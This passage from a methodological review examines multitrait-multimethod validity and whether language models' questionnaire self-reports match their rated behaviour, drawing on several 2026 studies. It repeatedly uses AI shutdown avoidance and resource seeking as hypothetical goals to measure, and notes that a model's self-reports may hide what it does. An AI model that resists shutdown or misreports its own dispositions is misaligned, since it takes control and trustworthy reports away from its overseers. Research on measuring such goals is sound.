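They concluded that the two methods measure related but distinct constructs. The comparison is evidence against the explanation that people have a single attitude and the methods differ only because of general habits of answering questionnaires or sorting quickly. It is weaker evidence against a distortion that affects the IAT for one attitude only, because the IAT was the only implicit measure. A second implicit method would have shown whether the implicit factor extends beyond the IAT, which psychologists still dispute. A study of AI goals that used only one agentic task would have the same weakness.

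Many published studies run a different set of nested comparisons, which Keith Widaman proposed in 1985. *Construct-related validity of the strengths and difficulties questionnaires*, which uses ratings by parents and by the children themselves, is one example. The researchers compare the full model with one that has no construct factors. They count a clear loss of fit as evidence of convergent validity, meaning a significant rise in chi-square and a change of more than .01 in the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1. For discriminant validity, they compare the full model with one in which the constructs correlate perfectly. For AI goals, this last comparison would show whether shutdown avoidance differs from resource seeking, but not whether a questionnaire and a task measure the same shutdown goal.

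A model can beat its rivals in these comparisons and still be inadequate. *A Novel Survey for Assessing Health‐Promoting School Practices and Capacity* reports that the full model fit better than its rivals, and treats this as evidence of convergent and discriminant validity, although the models missed the usual thresholds on most fit indices. The comparisons show only that the rivals were worse, not whether the factors in the winning model mean what their labels suggest.

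### What a method factor contains

Marsh's main objection to the full model is that the label "method" can be wrong. A factor gets that label only because scores from one method load on it. If the constructs in a study correlate strongly, the variance they share can end up in the method factors, and a researcher will then mistake it for error.

Marsh's clearest example involves six teachers who each rated 139 student essays on six aspects of writing, from mechanics to quality of style. In the full model, the ratings depended much more on the teacher factors than on the aspect factors, which would usually be taken to mean that the ratings mostly reflected the teachers' personal biases. But when Marsh added a measure of how well the students wrote at school, it correlated at .56 to .68 with the teacher factors and at only .14 to .30 with the aspect factors.

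The teachers didn't know the students and worked independently, so their biases are a poor explanation for this pattern. Marsh concluded that each teacher factor contained that teacher's view of the writing's general quality, and that the teacher factors correlated because the teachers agreed. When he forced the teacher factors to be uncorrelated, school performance correlated more strongly with the aspect factors (.71 to .89) and had no significant correlation with five of the six teacher factors. This version fitted somewhat worse than the full model, but its factors made far more sense.

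In the ambiguous matrix above, a factor model can likewise attribute the .18 that all scores share to either the methods or the goals, and a measure from outside the matrix can help settle which. If the shared part predicts behaviour unrelated to either method, it is hard to dismiss as method error.

Marsh found the same pattern in a study of 189 people's attitudes to the church. In the full model, how often they attended church correlated more strongly with every method factor than with any construct factor. This evidence is weaker because people reported their own attendance and may have brought the same response habits to that question. In the data on 817 students' academic self-concept, the factors mostly behaved as their labels implied as long as the model kept separate factors for the different kinds of self-concept. Students' views of their verbal and mathematical abilities were nearly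 unrelated, so there was less common variance that the model could wrongly assign to the method factors. This supports Campbell and Fiske's advice to include constructs that should be independent. An AI model's shutdown avoidance and resource seeking might both follow from a general tendency to pursue a task regardless of the consequences, and a full factor model could assign that tendency to the methods.

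Marsh recommended the correlated uniqueness model, which gave well-defined solutions in all three studies. It is less suitable for finding a second construct, because it has no method factor that a researcher could easily correlate with an outside measure. It also combines method-specific variance with random error, which can make a measure look less reliable than it is. In Eid's analysis of 515 people's habits and plans for sunbathing, the correlated uniqueness model gave reliabilities of .25 to .78 for six questions, while his own model gave .57 to .83. If an agentic task measured an enacted goal that the questionnaire did not, the correlated uniqueness model would combine the variance from that goal with random error.

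### Using an outside criterion

Checking a method factor against an outside criterion can help to identify a second construct. For shutdown avoidance, the criterion might be how often an AI model ignores genuine stop orders in ordinary use. This criterion shares neither the questionnaire's wording nor the task's scenario, so a method factor that predicts it may reflect a second construct.

It is only a candidate, because a method factor can also predict the criterion by picking up part of the intended goal. Suppose that the questionnaire and the task correlate at .50 without random error, and that the criterion correlates at .20 with the questionnaire and .50 with the task. If the questionnaire is the reference in Eid's model, the task's method factor correlates with the criterion at

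(.50 − .50 × .20) / √(1 − .50²) = .46

A positive value could arise even if the model has only one goal. If each measure captures that goal plus its own distortion, the questionnaire misses part of the goal, and the task's method factor contains some of that missing part.

A single goal can't explain a value as large as .46, though. If the goal is all that the two measures share, the product of their loadings on it must be .50. No loading can exceed 1, so the larger can be at most twice the smaller. If the criterion is related to both measures only through the goal, its correlation with the task can be at most twice its correlation with the questionnaire, but here the ratio is 2.5. Either the task also measures a second construct that matters for behaviour, or it shares a method effect with the criterion, perhaps because both involve the same coding software.

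Marsh acknowledges that a criterion may share method effects with the original scores without the researcher knowing it, and this is the main weakness of the test. Using several criteria from different settings would reduce the risk. If the questionnaire predicted what an AI model advises other agents to do about shutdown, while the task predicted what the AI does itself, a factor model with one goal and fixed loadings would be hard to defend. If a method factor predicts nothing, it may be pure distortion, or the researcher may have picked the wrong criterion.

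### Defining factors by the design

Another response to Marsh's objection is to settle what the factors mean before checking how well the model fits. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, use Eid and colleagues' (2008) distinction between two kinds of methods. *Interchangeable* methods are random draws from a pool of equivalent ones, such as students picked at random to rate a professor. *Structurally different* methods are fixed and can't replace one another, such as a person's own report and a parent's. For interchangeable methods, a model with a factor for every method is appropriate, provided that the method factors are uncorrelated and the loadings are equal across methods. For structurally different methods, the researcher should choose one method as the reference.

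Paraphrases of a shutdown question drawn at random from a large pool would be interchangeable. A questionnaire, an agentic task and a probe of activations are structurally different, so on this view the full model is the wrong choice for comparing them, even if it fits well.

Geiser and colleagues simulated data with one construct, three methods and three scores per method, and fitted both suitable and unsuitable models. When the methods were structurally different, models with a factor for every method and free loadings were more likely to produce an unstable method factor, with loadings or a variance indistinguishable from zero. Common fit measures often failed to detect the unsuitable models. A related simulation, *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, found that fit statistics were often better for a bifactor model, which has a general factor behind all scores,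 than for a model with the correlated factors that had produced most of the structure in the data.

Dropping an unstable method factor can unintentionally change what the construct factor means. Geiser and colleagues describe a study of quality of life in which the specific factor for mental health had a negative variance, so the researchers dropped it. The general factor then represented whatever the mental health scores had in common, which made mental health the reference by accident. In a study of shutdown avoidance, dropping the questionnaire factor would make the goal factor represent the model's stated goal, even if the paper still called it "shutdown avoidance".

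Choosing the reference in advance prevents this. The design can't determine whether a method factor is a distortion or a second construct, but it does make the outside test easier to interpret. With the questionnaire as the reference, the task factor contains whatever the task measures that the questionnaire doesn't predict. Marsh's teacher factors caused trouble because they were labelled as if they contained only bias. In Eid's model, a correlation between the task factor and behaviour elsewhere wouldn't contradict any assumption, and it would be a reason to look for an enacted goal that the questionnaire had missed.

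## Self-reports against rated behaviour in 25 language models

Few studies have measured the same constructs in many language models by both self-report and behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) did so with 25 models from 17 developers. The constructs are conversational habits such as caution and wordiness, not goals, but a study of goals would also need a reliable questionnaire, samples of behaviour and independent raters.

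Earlier studies had mostly given language models questionnaires written for people. If the scores failed to predict behaviour, that could have been because human traits such as extraversion don't suit language models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about tendencies that researchers had documented in language models, such as hedging, refusing harmless requests and agreeing too readily with users. The items cover 12 tendencies, each with 20 direct statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with a choice of four replies. Every model answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

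Contreras then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the direct statements. This method looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, without fixing the groups in advance. The analysis produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on one of them. The factors are Responsiveness (adapting to the user), Deference, Guardedness (caution and refusal), Boldness (originality and confidence) and Verbosity (unrequested detail, disclaimers and offers of further help).

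### Stable self-descriptions, weak predictions

The scales are very reliable by the usual standard. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from the number of items and how strongly they correlate, was at least .930 for every factor. The ten Boldness items, for example, reached .930 with an average correlation of about .57. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or more with scores from the last 15.

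To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 prompts. In one prompt, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, which gives the model a chance to defer or object. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Three language models acting as judges rated the full set, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models. People and judges used the same five statements, one for each factor. The statement for Guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

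Contreras averaged each model's ratings and correlated them across the 25 models. Human and judge ratings correlated at .51 on average over the five factors. Self-reports correlated with human ratings at .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18) and with judge ratings at .13.

| Factor | Alpha of self-report | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with human ratings | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
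| Responsiveness | .972 | .47 | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | .974 | .31 | −.10 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | .936 | .62 | about −.14 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .930 | .50 | .10 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .940 | .31 | .40 | .71 |

Random error in the human ratings is not enough to explain the weak correlations. Guardedness has the most reliable human ratings and one of the lowest correlations. The top of the interval for the average correlation is .18, and dividing it by the average maximum that the reliabilities allow raises it only to about .28. The correlations for individual factors are much less certain, because with 25 models each has a margin of roughly .35 to .45 on either side.

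Verbosity is the exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71% of the maximum that its reliabilities allow, so random error could account for most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. But the result depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rated its own verbosity 3.7 standard deviations below the average self-rating, and people also rated it low. In the standardised scores that Contreras lists for each model, self-reports and human ratings of verbosity correlate at about .35 with GPT-5.4 Nano included and about .11 without it. Self-reported verbosity also only weakly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

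The correlations within the questionnaire suggest method variance. Across models, Responsiveness correlated at −.63 with Boldness, and Deference at −.64 with Guardedness. Both correlations are stronger than any between a self-report and the human ratings of the same factor, so the scores fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion.

The scoring key is one possible reason. A model earns points for disagreeing with every Responsiveness and Deference statement and for agreeing with every statement on the other three factors. For example, it gains Boldness points both for agreeing that it states things plainly without qualifying language and for agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. A general habit of agreeing would lower the first two scores and raise the other three, which matches the signs of both correlations. Contreras acknowledges that this habit may also inflate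 the alphas.

Most surprisingly, direct statements and scenarios about the same tendency correlated at −.067 on average, although both are self-reports and should rank the models in a similar order. The scenarios may be a poor measure, because each tendency has only five of them, and asking the same five questions 30 times doesn't show how a model would answer others. Still, the near-zero correlation means that the high alphas apply to only one way of asking.

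### Testing for a single factor

With three measures of one construct, a researcher can test whether a single factor could produce all the correlations among them. Suppose self-reports load *a* on the factor, judge ratings load *b* and human ratings load *c*, with no negative loadings and nothing else in common. Self-reports and judge ratings then correlate at *ab*, human and judge ratings at *bc*, and self-reports and human ratings at *ac*. Multiplying the first two gives

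*ab* × *bc* = *ac* × *b*²

*b*² is the share of variance in the judge ratings that comes from the factor, so it can't exceed 1, and the product on the left can't exceed *ac*. This means self-reports must correlate with human ratings at least as strongly as the product of each one's correlation with judge ratings.

On Responsiveness, judge ratings correlated at .53 with self-reports and at .59 with human ratings. Contreras puts the product of these two correlations at .32 (the rounded figures give .31). Self-reports and human ratings correlated at .18. To fit these values, *b*² would have to be about 1.8, so the factor would have to explain 180% of the variance in the judge ratings. This is impossible, and full factor models often fail because they produce solutions of this kind.

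Noisy human ratings alone can't produce this pattern. Noise lowers *c*, which appears once on each side of the comparison, so it shrinks the .18 and the .32 in the same proportion. The test is also lenient because it treats the judge ratings as error-free. If only 80% of the variance in the judge ratings were repeatable, the minimum would rise from .32 to .40.

Even so, 25 models are too few to reject a single factor. By the standard formula, a sample correlation of .18 across 25 models has a 95% interval of about −.23 to .54, which includes .32. The other two correlations are also uncertain. Contreras resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty of the whole comparison and found a gap of −.14 with an interval of −.36 to .07. If the gap stayed the same size, excluding zero from such an interval would take about 60 models.

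A second test is whether self-reports agree more with the judges than with people. The difference between .53 and .18 is just significant (p = .042), but Contreras notes that it would not remain significant after correcting for testing five factors.

The result's history is another reason for caution. An earlier version of the paper gave the correlation between self-reports and human ratings as .04 and concluded that no single construct could explain all three measures. Contreras later found that the scoring had failed to reverse some items. After correction, the result was no longer a formal rejection, only a suggestive pattern. The scores listed for each model raise further doubt, because in that list human and judge ratings of Responsiveness correlate at about .10 instead of .59, and self-reports and judge ratings at about .24 instead of .53. With those values, the minimum would be only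 about .02, and the observed correlation would easily exceed it.

Passing the test would not have established a single factor either, because two correlated constructs could produce the same three correlations. A one-factor model has three loadings to fit to three correlations, so it fits perfectly unless a loading would need an impossible value.

If the gap is real, self-reports and judge ratings share something that human ratings don't. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks don't seem to be the cause, because controlling for them raised the correlation between self-reports and judge ratings from .53 to .67. Contreras suggests that training gives language models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. In a study of shutdown avoidance that used a language model to score its agentic tasks,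 the questionnaire and task scores might likewise agree for reasons unrelated to shutdown.

### Why an earlier study found agreement

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, using a multitrait-multimethod analysis. They gave 18 models two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, about the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They required correlations between the two questionnaires to be at least .40 higher, on average, for the same trait than for different traits. According to Contreras, the same-trait correlations reached about .80 to .90 for the largest models trained to follow instructions.

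The two questionnaires hardly count as different methods. Both present a short description and ask for a rating on a five-point scale, so a habit in how a model answers such items would affect both. Comparing traits guards against a habit that raises all scores together. It gives less protection if a model has learned which statements people associate with extraversion and answers both questionnaires accordingly.

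The unit of analysis also differs. Serapio-García and colleagues analysed each model separately, using 1,250 variations of the prompt. These combined instructions with 50 personal descriptions, such as a person who likes to remodel homes, and told the model to answer in character. The model answered both questionnaires under each variation. A high correlation therefore means that a prompt that makes one model sound more extraverted on one questionnaire also does so on the other.

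Such a result is compatible with Contreras's. Every model might score higher on both questionnaires and become chattier when it plays an outgoing character, so correlations across characters would be high within each model. But among models playing no character, those that describe themselves as chatty might be no chattier than the rest.

Serapio-García and colleagues also looked beyond questionnaires. They instructed models to display a trait at a chosen level and found that the social media posts the models wrote changed accordingly. This covers two methods, but the differences came from explicit instructions. It shows that a model can follow an instruction in both formats, not that its usual self-description predicts its usual behaviour.

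### Closer matches between statements and behaviour

The low correlations in Contreras's study might partly reflect a poor match between the self-report questions and the rated behaviour. The Responsiveness scale has 29 statements drawn from 11 of the 12 tendencies, while raters judged only whether a reply addressed the user's specific situation. Contreras also took the 20 prompts from an earlier pool and reassigned them to the five factors.

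Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used more closely matched measures of self-report and behaviour. They took 155 statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote each as a tendency in giving advice. They then generated situational judgement tests from these statements. In each test, a user describes a dilemma with two courses of action, one that supports the statement and one that opposes it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 scenarios remained. To test the checkers, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

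All 25 models in this study rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a rating of 4 and a rate of 50% needn't represent the same level of impulsiveness. The comparison also used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so the human votes were fairly evenly split too. In the score equation, a gap between average levels may come entirely from the intercepts.

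The rankings are more informative. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-reports often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in their advice. They show this in graphs without correlation coefficients, so the strength of the relationship is hard to compare with Contreras's .09. Within single models, stronger agreement with a statement didn't consistently go with more advice that followed it, and for several traits the trend was negative. People had confirmed that each scenario tested its statement, so a mismatch in content is a less likely explanation here. The self-reports and the advice still differed in format, because the models had to recommend one action in at most two sentences.

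Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, measured three constructs (sexism, racism and morality) in 17 models, using a questionnaire and a practical task for each. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on everyday dilemmas. The questionnaires correlated with each other as expected from research on people, but none predicted behaviour in its task. For sexism and racism, questionnaire and task results correlated negatively, from weakly to strongly.

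Jung and colleagues count the expected correlations between questionnaires, such as the positive one between sexism and racism, as evidence of convergent validity. But those two questionnaires share a method, and their scores correlate positively while questionnaire and task scores for the same construct correlate negatively. Method variance produces this pattern. Training models to reject prejudiced statements could lower both questionnaire scores without changing the letters or the housing advice. Sexism and racism may also be related in models, as they are in people, so method variance may not account for the whole correlation.

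The negative correlations are harder to interpret. With 17 models, a correlation has to exceed about .48 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The tasks may also measure more than prejudice. Desai and colleagues suspected that knowledge of real inequality affected one bias benchmark, and it could affect recommendations about neighbourhoods too.

### What remains of the four explanations

Random error is the least plausible general explanation. The self-reports in Contreras's study were almost identical across sets of runs, and correcting for noise in the human ratings left four of the five correlations small. Random error remains plausible for Verbosity. It may also affect the 17-model study, where reversing the order of the answer options made the questionnaire answers substantially less consistent. That inconsistency would be random error if the order varied by chance, but method variance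 if the order was fixed.

Method variance could still explain the disagreement, but it would have to be much larger than a mild bias in an otherwise sound questionnaire. If Contreras's self-reports and human ratings measure the same construct and depend on it equally, the construct's share of the repeatable variance equals the corrected correlation. Even with the generous average of .28, the methods would have to account for the other 72%.

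The idea that models have a stated disposition and a separate enacted one also fits the weak correlations between self-reports and behaviour, but it does not easily explain the −.067 correlation between direct statements and scenarios. If both formats measured the same stated disposition, they should agree, unless the five scenarios measured it very badly. Alternatively, choosing a reply in a scenario may be closer to behaviour than rating a statement about oneself, in which case the scenario scores should correlate with the human ratings. Contreras compared only the direct-statement scores with those ratings but has released the scenario data, so other researchers could check.

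Models differ consistently in how they describe themselves, and people and judges broadly agree on how their replies differ, so the strongest form of the claim that models have no settled dispositions is untenable. A weaker form is still possible, in which each format and set of prompts produces its own stable ranking of the models. People and judges rated replies to the same 20 prompts, so their agreement doesn't show that the models would keep their order on other prompts. When Contreras used only the four prompts intended for each factor, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings rose to .35 for Guardedness and fell from .18 to −.42 for Responsiveness. These shifts may be due to chance, because four prompts give very few ratings per model and the human ratings of Responsiveness then had a reliability of about zero. Randomly splitting a larger set of prompts in half would show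 whether the models keep their order from one half to the other.

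## Answer bias in 56 language models

On each of Contreras's scales, agreeing with any item moved the score in the same direction, so a habit of agreeing could inflate the scale's reliability. Psychologists guard against this by mixing two kinds of items. Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item, such as "I worry about things", raises the neuroticism score, and agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone with a habit of agreeing agrees with both.

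*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) used this contrast to compare 56 language models with people. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The models answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, which counts as five instruments, and 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking. The human data were existing answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk. In the main analysis, each model answered every item once, in a fresh conversation, with random sampling switched off.

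### Separating the construct from the bias

Meyer and colleagues assume that two things move a model's answers systematically. One is its level on the construct, *C*. The other is its answer bias, *B*, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of what the item says. On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3, and a model's average answers are

forward items: *C* + *B*

reverse items: 6 − *C* + *B*

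The bias pushes both averages the same way, and the construct pushes them in opposite directions. The constant 6 doesn't affect how the averages vary between models, so their covariance is

cov(*C* + *B*, *B* − *C*) = cov(*C*, *B*) − var(*C*) + var(*B*) − cov(*B*, *C*) = var(*B*) − var(*C*)

The sign of the covariance therefore shows which variance is larger. The covariance is negative if models differ mainly in the construct, because those with high forward averages then have low reverse averages, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. This holds even if the construct and the bias are correlated, because the two terms that contain their covariance cancel.

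If the two are uncorrelated, both averages have the variance var(*C*) + var(*B*), and the correlation between them, *r*, also gives the bias's share of that variance:

bias share = var(*B*) / (var(*C*) + var(*B*)) = (1 + *r*) / 2

The same two averages give an estimate of *C* and *B* for a single model. Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse ones. Half the difference is 0.4, and adding this to the midpoint of 3 gives a construct estimate of 3.4. Half the sum is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the bias estimate is 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward items would give the model a neuroticism score of 4.2, well above the midpoint, and it would look anxious. One who used only the reverse items would give it a score of 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, below the midpoint, and it would look calm.

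The sum and the difference are easy to mix up. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, correct their earlier audit, in which language models answered a work survey in the role of Lithuanian employees. The audit measured agreement bias as the forward average minus the reverse average, but that difference measures how closely the answers follow the content. It also reversed the human answers to reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. After both corrections, the excess agreement of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini fell from 1.29 to 0.21 human standard deviations.

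### Opposite patterns in models and people

The correlations between forward and reverse averages were positive in models and negative in people for all five traits.

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .73 | .63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | .64 | .57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | .81 | .74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | .61 | .55 | −.69 |
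| Neuroticism | .68 | .59 | −.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the systematic variance between models and 9–16% of that between people. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items, which puts their construct estimates at the midpoint. Without them, the bias share is still about 78–87%. Fifty-six models are a small sample, but even the lowest 95% confidence bound in the full set, .42 for Agreeableness, implies a bias share of 71%. The uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests, because it treats the models as independent and the sample includes several sizes of the same model family.

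Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open-weight models, the size of the bias correlated at −.14 to −.25 with the logarithm of the parameter count, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was significant, but with 46 models a correlation has to be stronger than about ±.29 to reach significance, so bias may still decline moderately with model size.

The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for Agreeableness and Neuroticism. The proprietary models' median bias matched that of individual people on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness and was about twice as large on Openness and Extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare models with the average human, using 14 instruments that had items in both directions. The mean bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.09 for the average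 human. They argue that averaging people removes the noise in individual answers. But averaging also cancels one person's habit of agreeing with another's habit of disagreeing, which makes the models look worse by comparison.

### Reliability that depends on wording

Answer bias also explains why questionnaires can seem very reliable when models take them. If all items are forward-keyed, a shared bias makes the answers correlate, just as a shared construct would. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was sometimes negative, down to −.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −.95 in models and −.41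 in people.

One would expect negative alphas from bias alone. Suppose that ten items measure only bias, and that the raw answers to any two correlate at .30. If all ten are forward-keyed, alpha is .81. If five are reverse-keyed, the researcher reverses those answers before scoring. The 20 pairs of items with the same keying still correlate at .30, but the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −.30. The average correlation is about −.03, and alpha drops to −.48, even though the models' behaviour is the same in both cases.

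Meyer and colleagues checked several other explanations. They varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether they read its answer from the text or from next-token probabilities, and whether they reversed the order of the answer options. The relationship between keying and apparent reliability held in all ten conditions, with correlations from −.83 to −.95, and was about equally strong in smaller and larger models. They ran these prompt variations only on the open-weight models, so the results for proprietary models come from one format. Language models often handle negation badly, which could distort answers to items such as "I don't worry", but leaving out the negated reverse items changed the correlations in the table by at most .08.

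Random error is not a good explanation either, because each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size. The bias was most stable within one questionnaire and less stable between self-reports and tasks, as one would expect of method variance. Its cause is unclear. Meyer and colleagues doubt that it is sycophancy, because some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others the low end. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun (2025) tested almost 38,000 variations of survey-style questions and found that language models tended to answer "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree.

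### Finding method variance inside one method

In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, a researcher can detect method variance only where it affects several constructs. Balanced items remove this limitation for one kind of method variance, the tendency to agree. If a model leans towards agreement only on questions about shutdown, the lean appears in the sum of its forward and reverse averages, even if the study measures no other goal and uses no other method.

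Balancing also improves the matrix itself. In the earlier example of method variance, the method accounted for 36% of the variance in a questionnaire score, which made scores for unrelated goals correlate at .36. If all of that variance came from answer bias, balanced items would cancel it in the total score, and the questionnaire scores for different goals would correlate at 0. The correlation between the questionnaire and the agentic task for the same goal would rise from .36 to .36/√.64 = .45, because the questionnaire would have less irrelevant variance.

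The same logic applies to choice tasks. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that tends to pick the letter B will look risk-seeking. Swapping the labels separates a preference for risk from a preference for the letter. Suppose a model chooses to avoid shutdown in 70% of scenarios when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second. Its rate of avoiding shutdown is 55%, the average of the two, and its preference for the first position adds or subtracts 15 points depending on the order.

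*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) balanced the order of options in this way and found mostly small order effects. The main exception was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which favoured the last option by 23.3 percentage points in yes/no questions and the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly. A bias estimate from one format therefore can't correct scores from another.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, argue that the forward-reverse correlation doesn't apply to every choice task. Their benchmark measures cultural values with pairs of defensible actions, such as one that is more obedient and one that is more independent. Because neither option negates the other and there is no scale midpoint, they argue, an item that lists its options in the opposite order is not a reverse-keyed item. This is a fair objection to comparing different items, which differ in content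 as well as order, but it doesn't apply to presenting the same item in both orders.

Didenko and colleagues accept the wider warning, and their own benchmark illustrates it. The second option added to the score in 129 of the 141 items they could classify, and the order was fixed in the main run, so any model that tends to pick second options would seem to hold more secular or independent values. They fixed the order because a pilot had found no substantial order effects, but the records don't include the pilot's size or which models it used. They plan to rerun some models with the options in both orders.

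One of the choice tasks used by Meyer and colleagues, a set of described gambles, has a related problem. The position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that avoids risk with gains and takes risks with losses may therefore pick the same letter throughout, and the equation would count its risk preferences as answer bias. The personality items, which produced the main correlations, don't have this flaw.

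### Biases that balanced items miss

Balanced items reveal only biases that ignore content. A model trained to deny survival motives would reject "I would resist being switched off" and accept "I would let myself be switched off". Because its answers depend only on content, its bias estimate would be zero and its construct estimate would show strong acceptance of shutdown. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis counts socially desirable answers as construct variance. If such answers explain some of the differences between models, the share that comes from real personality is smaller than 10–19%.

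Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measure this bias by giving a model the same questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once to make a good impression. The difference between the scores shows how far the model can move its answers towards the desirable end. But if training has already moved its "honest" answers there, the difference will be small, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that those answers were free of the bias.

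A bias share of 81–90% isn't evidence that the construct doesn't exist, because the share is a ratio that rises when models differ little on the construct. Suppose the bias variance is 0.10. If the construct variance is 0.60, the bias share is 14%. If similar training makes the models nearly alike and reduces the construct variance to 0.02, the share rises to 83%, even though no model has become more biased. If every model accepted shutdown equally and sincerely, even a good questionnaire would have a bias share of 100%.

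On Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, the proprietary models' bias was about as large as that of individual people, but their forward and reverse averages did not show the negative correlation found in people. This may be partly because the models differed from each other much less than people do, although ten models are too few to be confident. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models on a Big Five questionnaire and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. However, the open-weight models in the study by Meyer and colleagues also had larger biases than people, so similarity between models can't fully explain their results.

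The questionnaires may also be unsuitable for language models. Meyer and colleagues kept the wording written for people, including items such as "I like to go to parties", which have no obvious meaning for a model. Zierahn and colleagues found that the human items did not adequately represent the traits in language models, but that items adapted for models could. A model with no basis for answering an item may default to a number it often gives, and it might answer a clear question about its own conduct differently. Meyer and colleagues' results therefore give little indication of how large the bias would be in a questionnaire about goals.

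There is evidence that models differ in stable ways that answer bias can't explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten open-weight models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how moral each word is, and repeated every rating five times. They separated a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from its reactions to particular words, which accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from those of other models.

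Meyer and colleagues' equation has no separate term for reactions of this kind. Anything specific to one item goes into the error term, although most of that term should repeat when sampling is switched off. A model could therefore have a stable response to each item without having a consistent level of neuroticism or risk-taking across items. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences in word ratings predict how models behave.

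## Stated and enacted values when the answer format or conversation changes

Correlations among existing measures rarely show why the measures disagree, because they usually differ in many ways at once. Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of a method while keeping the intended construct the same. Two experiments from 2026 did this with measures of what models say and what they do. One changed the answers a model could give, and the other changed whether a model could still see its questionnaire answers when it acted.

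### Letting models decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested whether 24 language models choose actions that match their stated priorities among 16 values. The values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, come from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To get each model's stated ranking, the researchers asked it which value should take priority in every possible pair. To get its enacted ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the other action, and they converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings. They then calculated the rank correlation between each model's two rankings.

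The study compared three answer formats. In the first, the model had to pick a side in both the value questions and the dilemmas. In the second, it could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the value questions. In the third, it could give these neutral answers in the dilemmas as well. Neutral answers never counted towards a ranking.

When both the value questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the correlation between stated and enacted values varied widely between models and was about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Allowing neutral answers to the value questions raised it markedly across models, to about .7 for Llama. Allowing them in the dilemmas too brought it to near zero or below for many models. More capable models had higher correlations in the second format (.58 across 16 models) but not in the first (−.20) or third (−.04).

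A correlation over 16 values is imprecise. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about −.33 to .63 for a correlation of .2 and .31 to .89 for one of .7, so the change in Llama alone would be weak evidence. The wording may have changed along with the options, because the first format reproduced an older protocol and the second used new templates about values in conflict.

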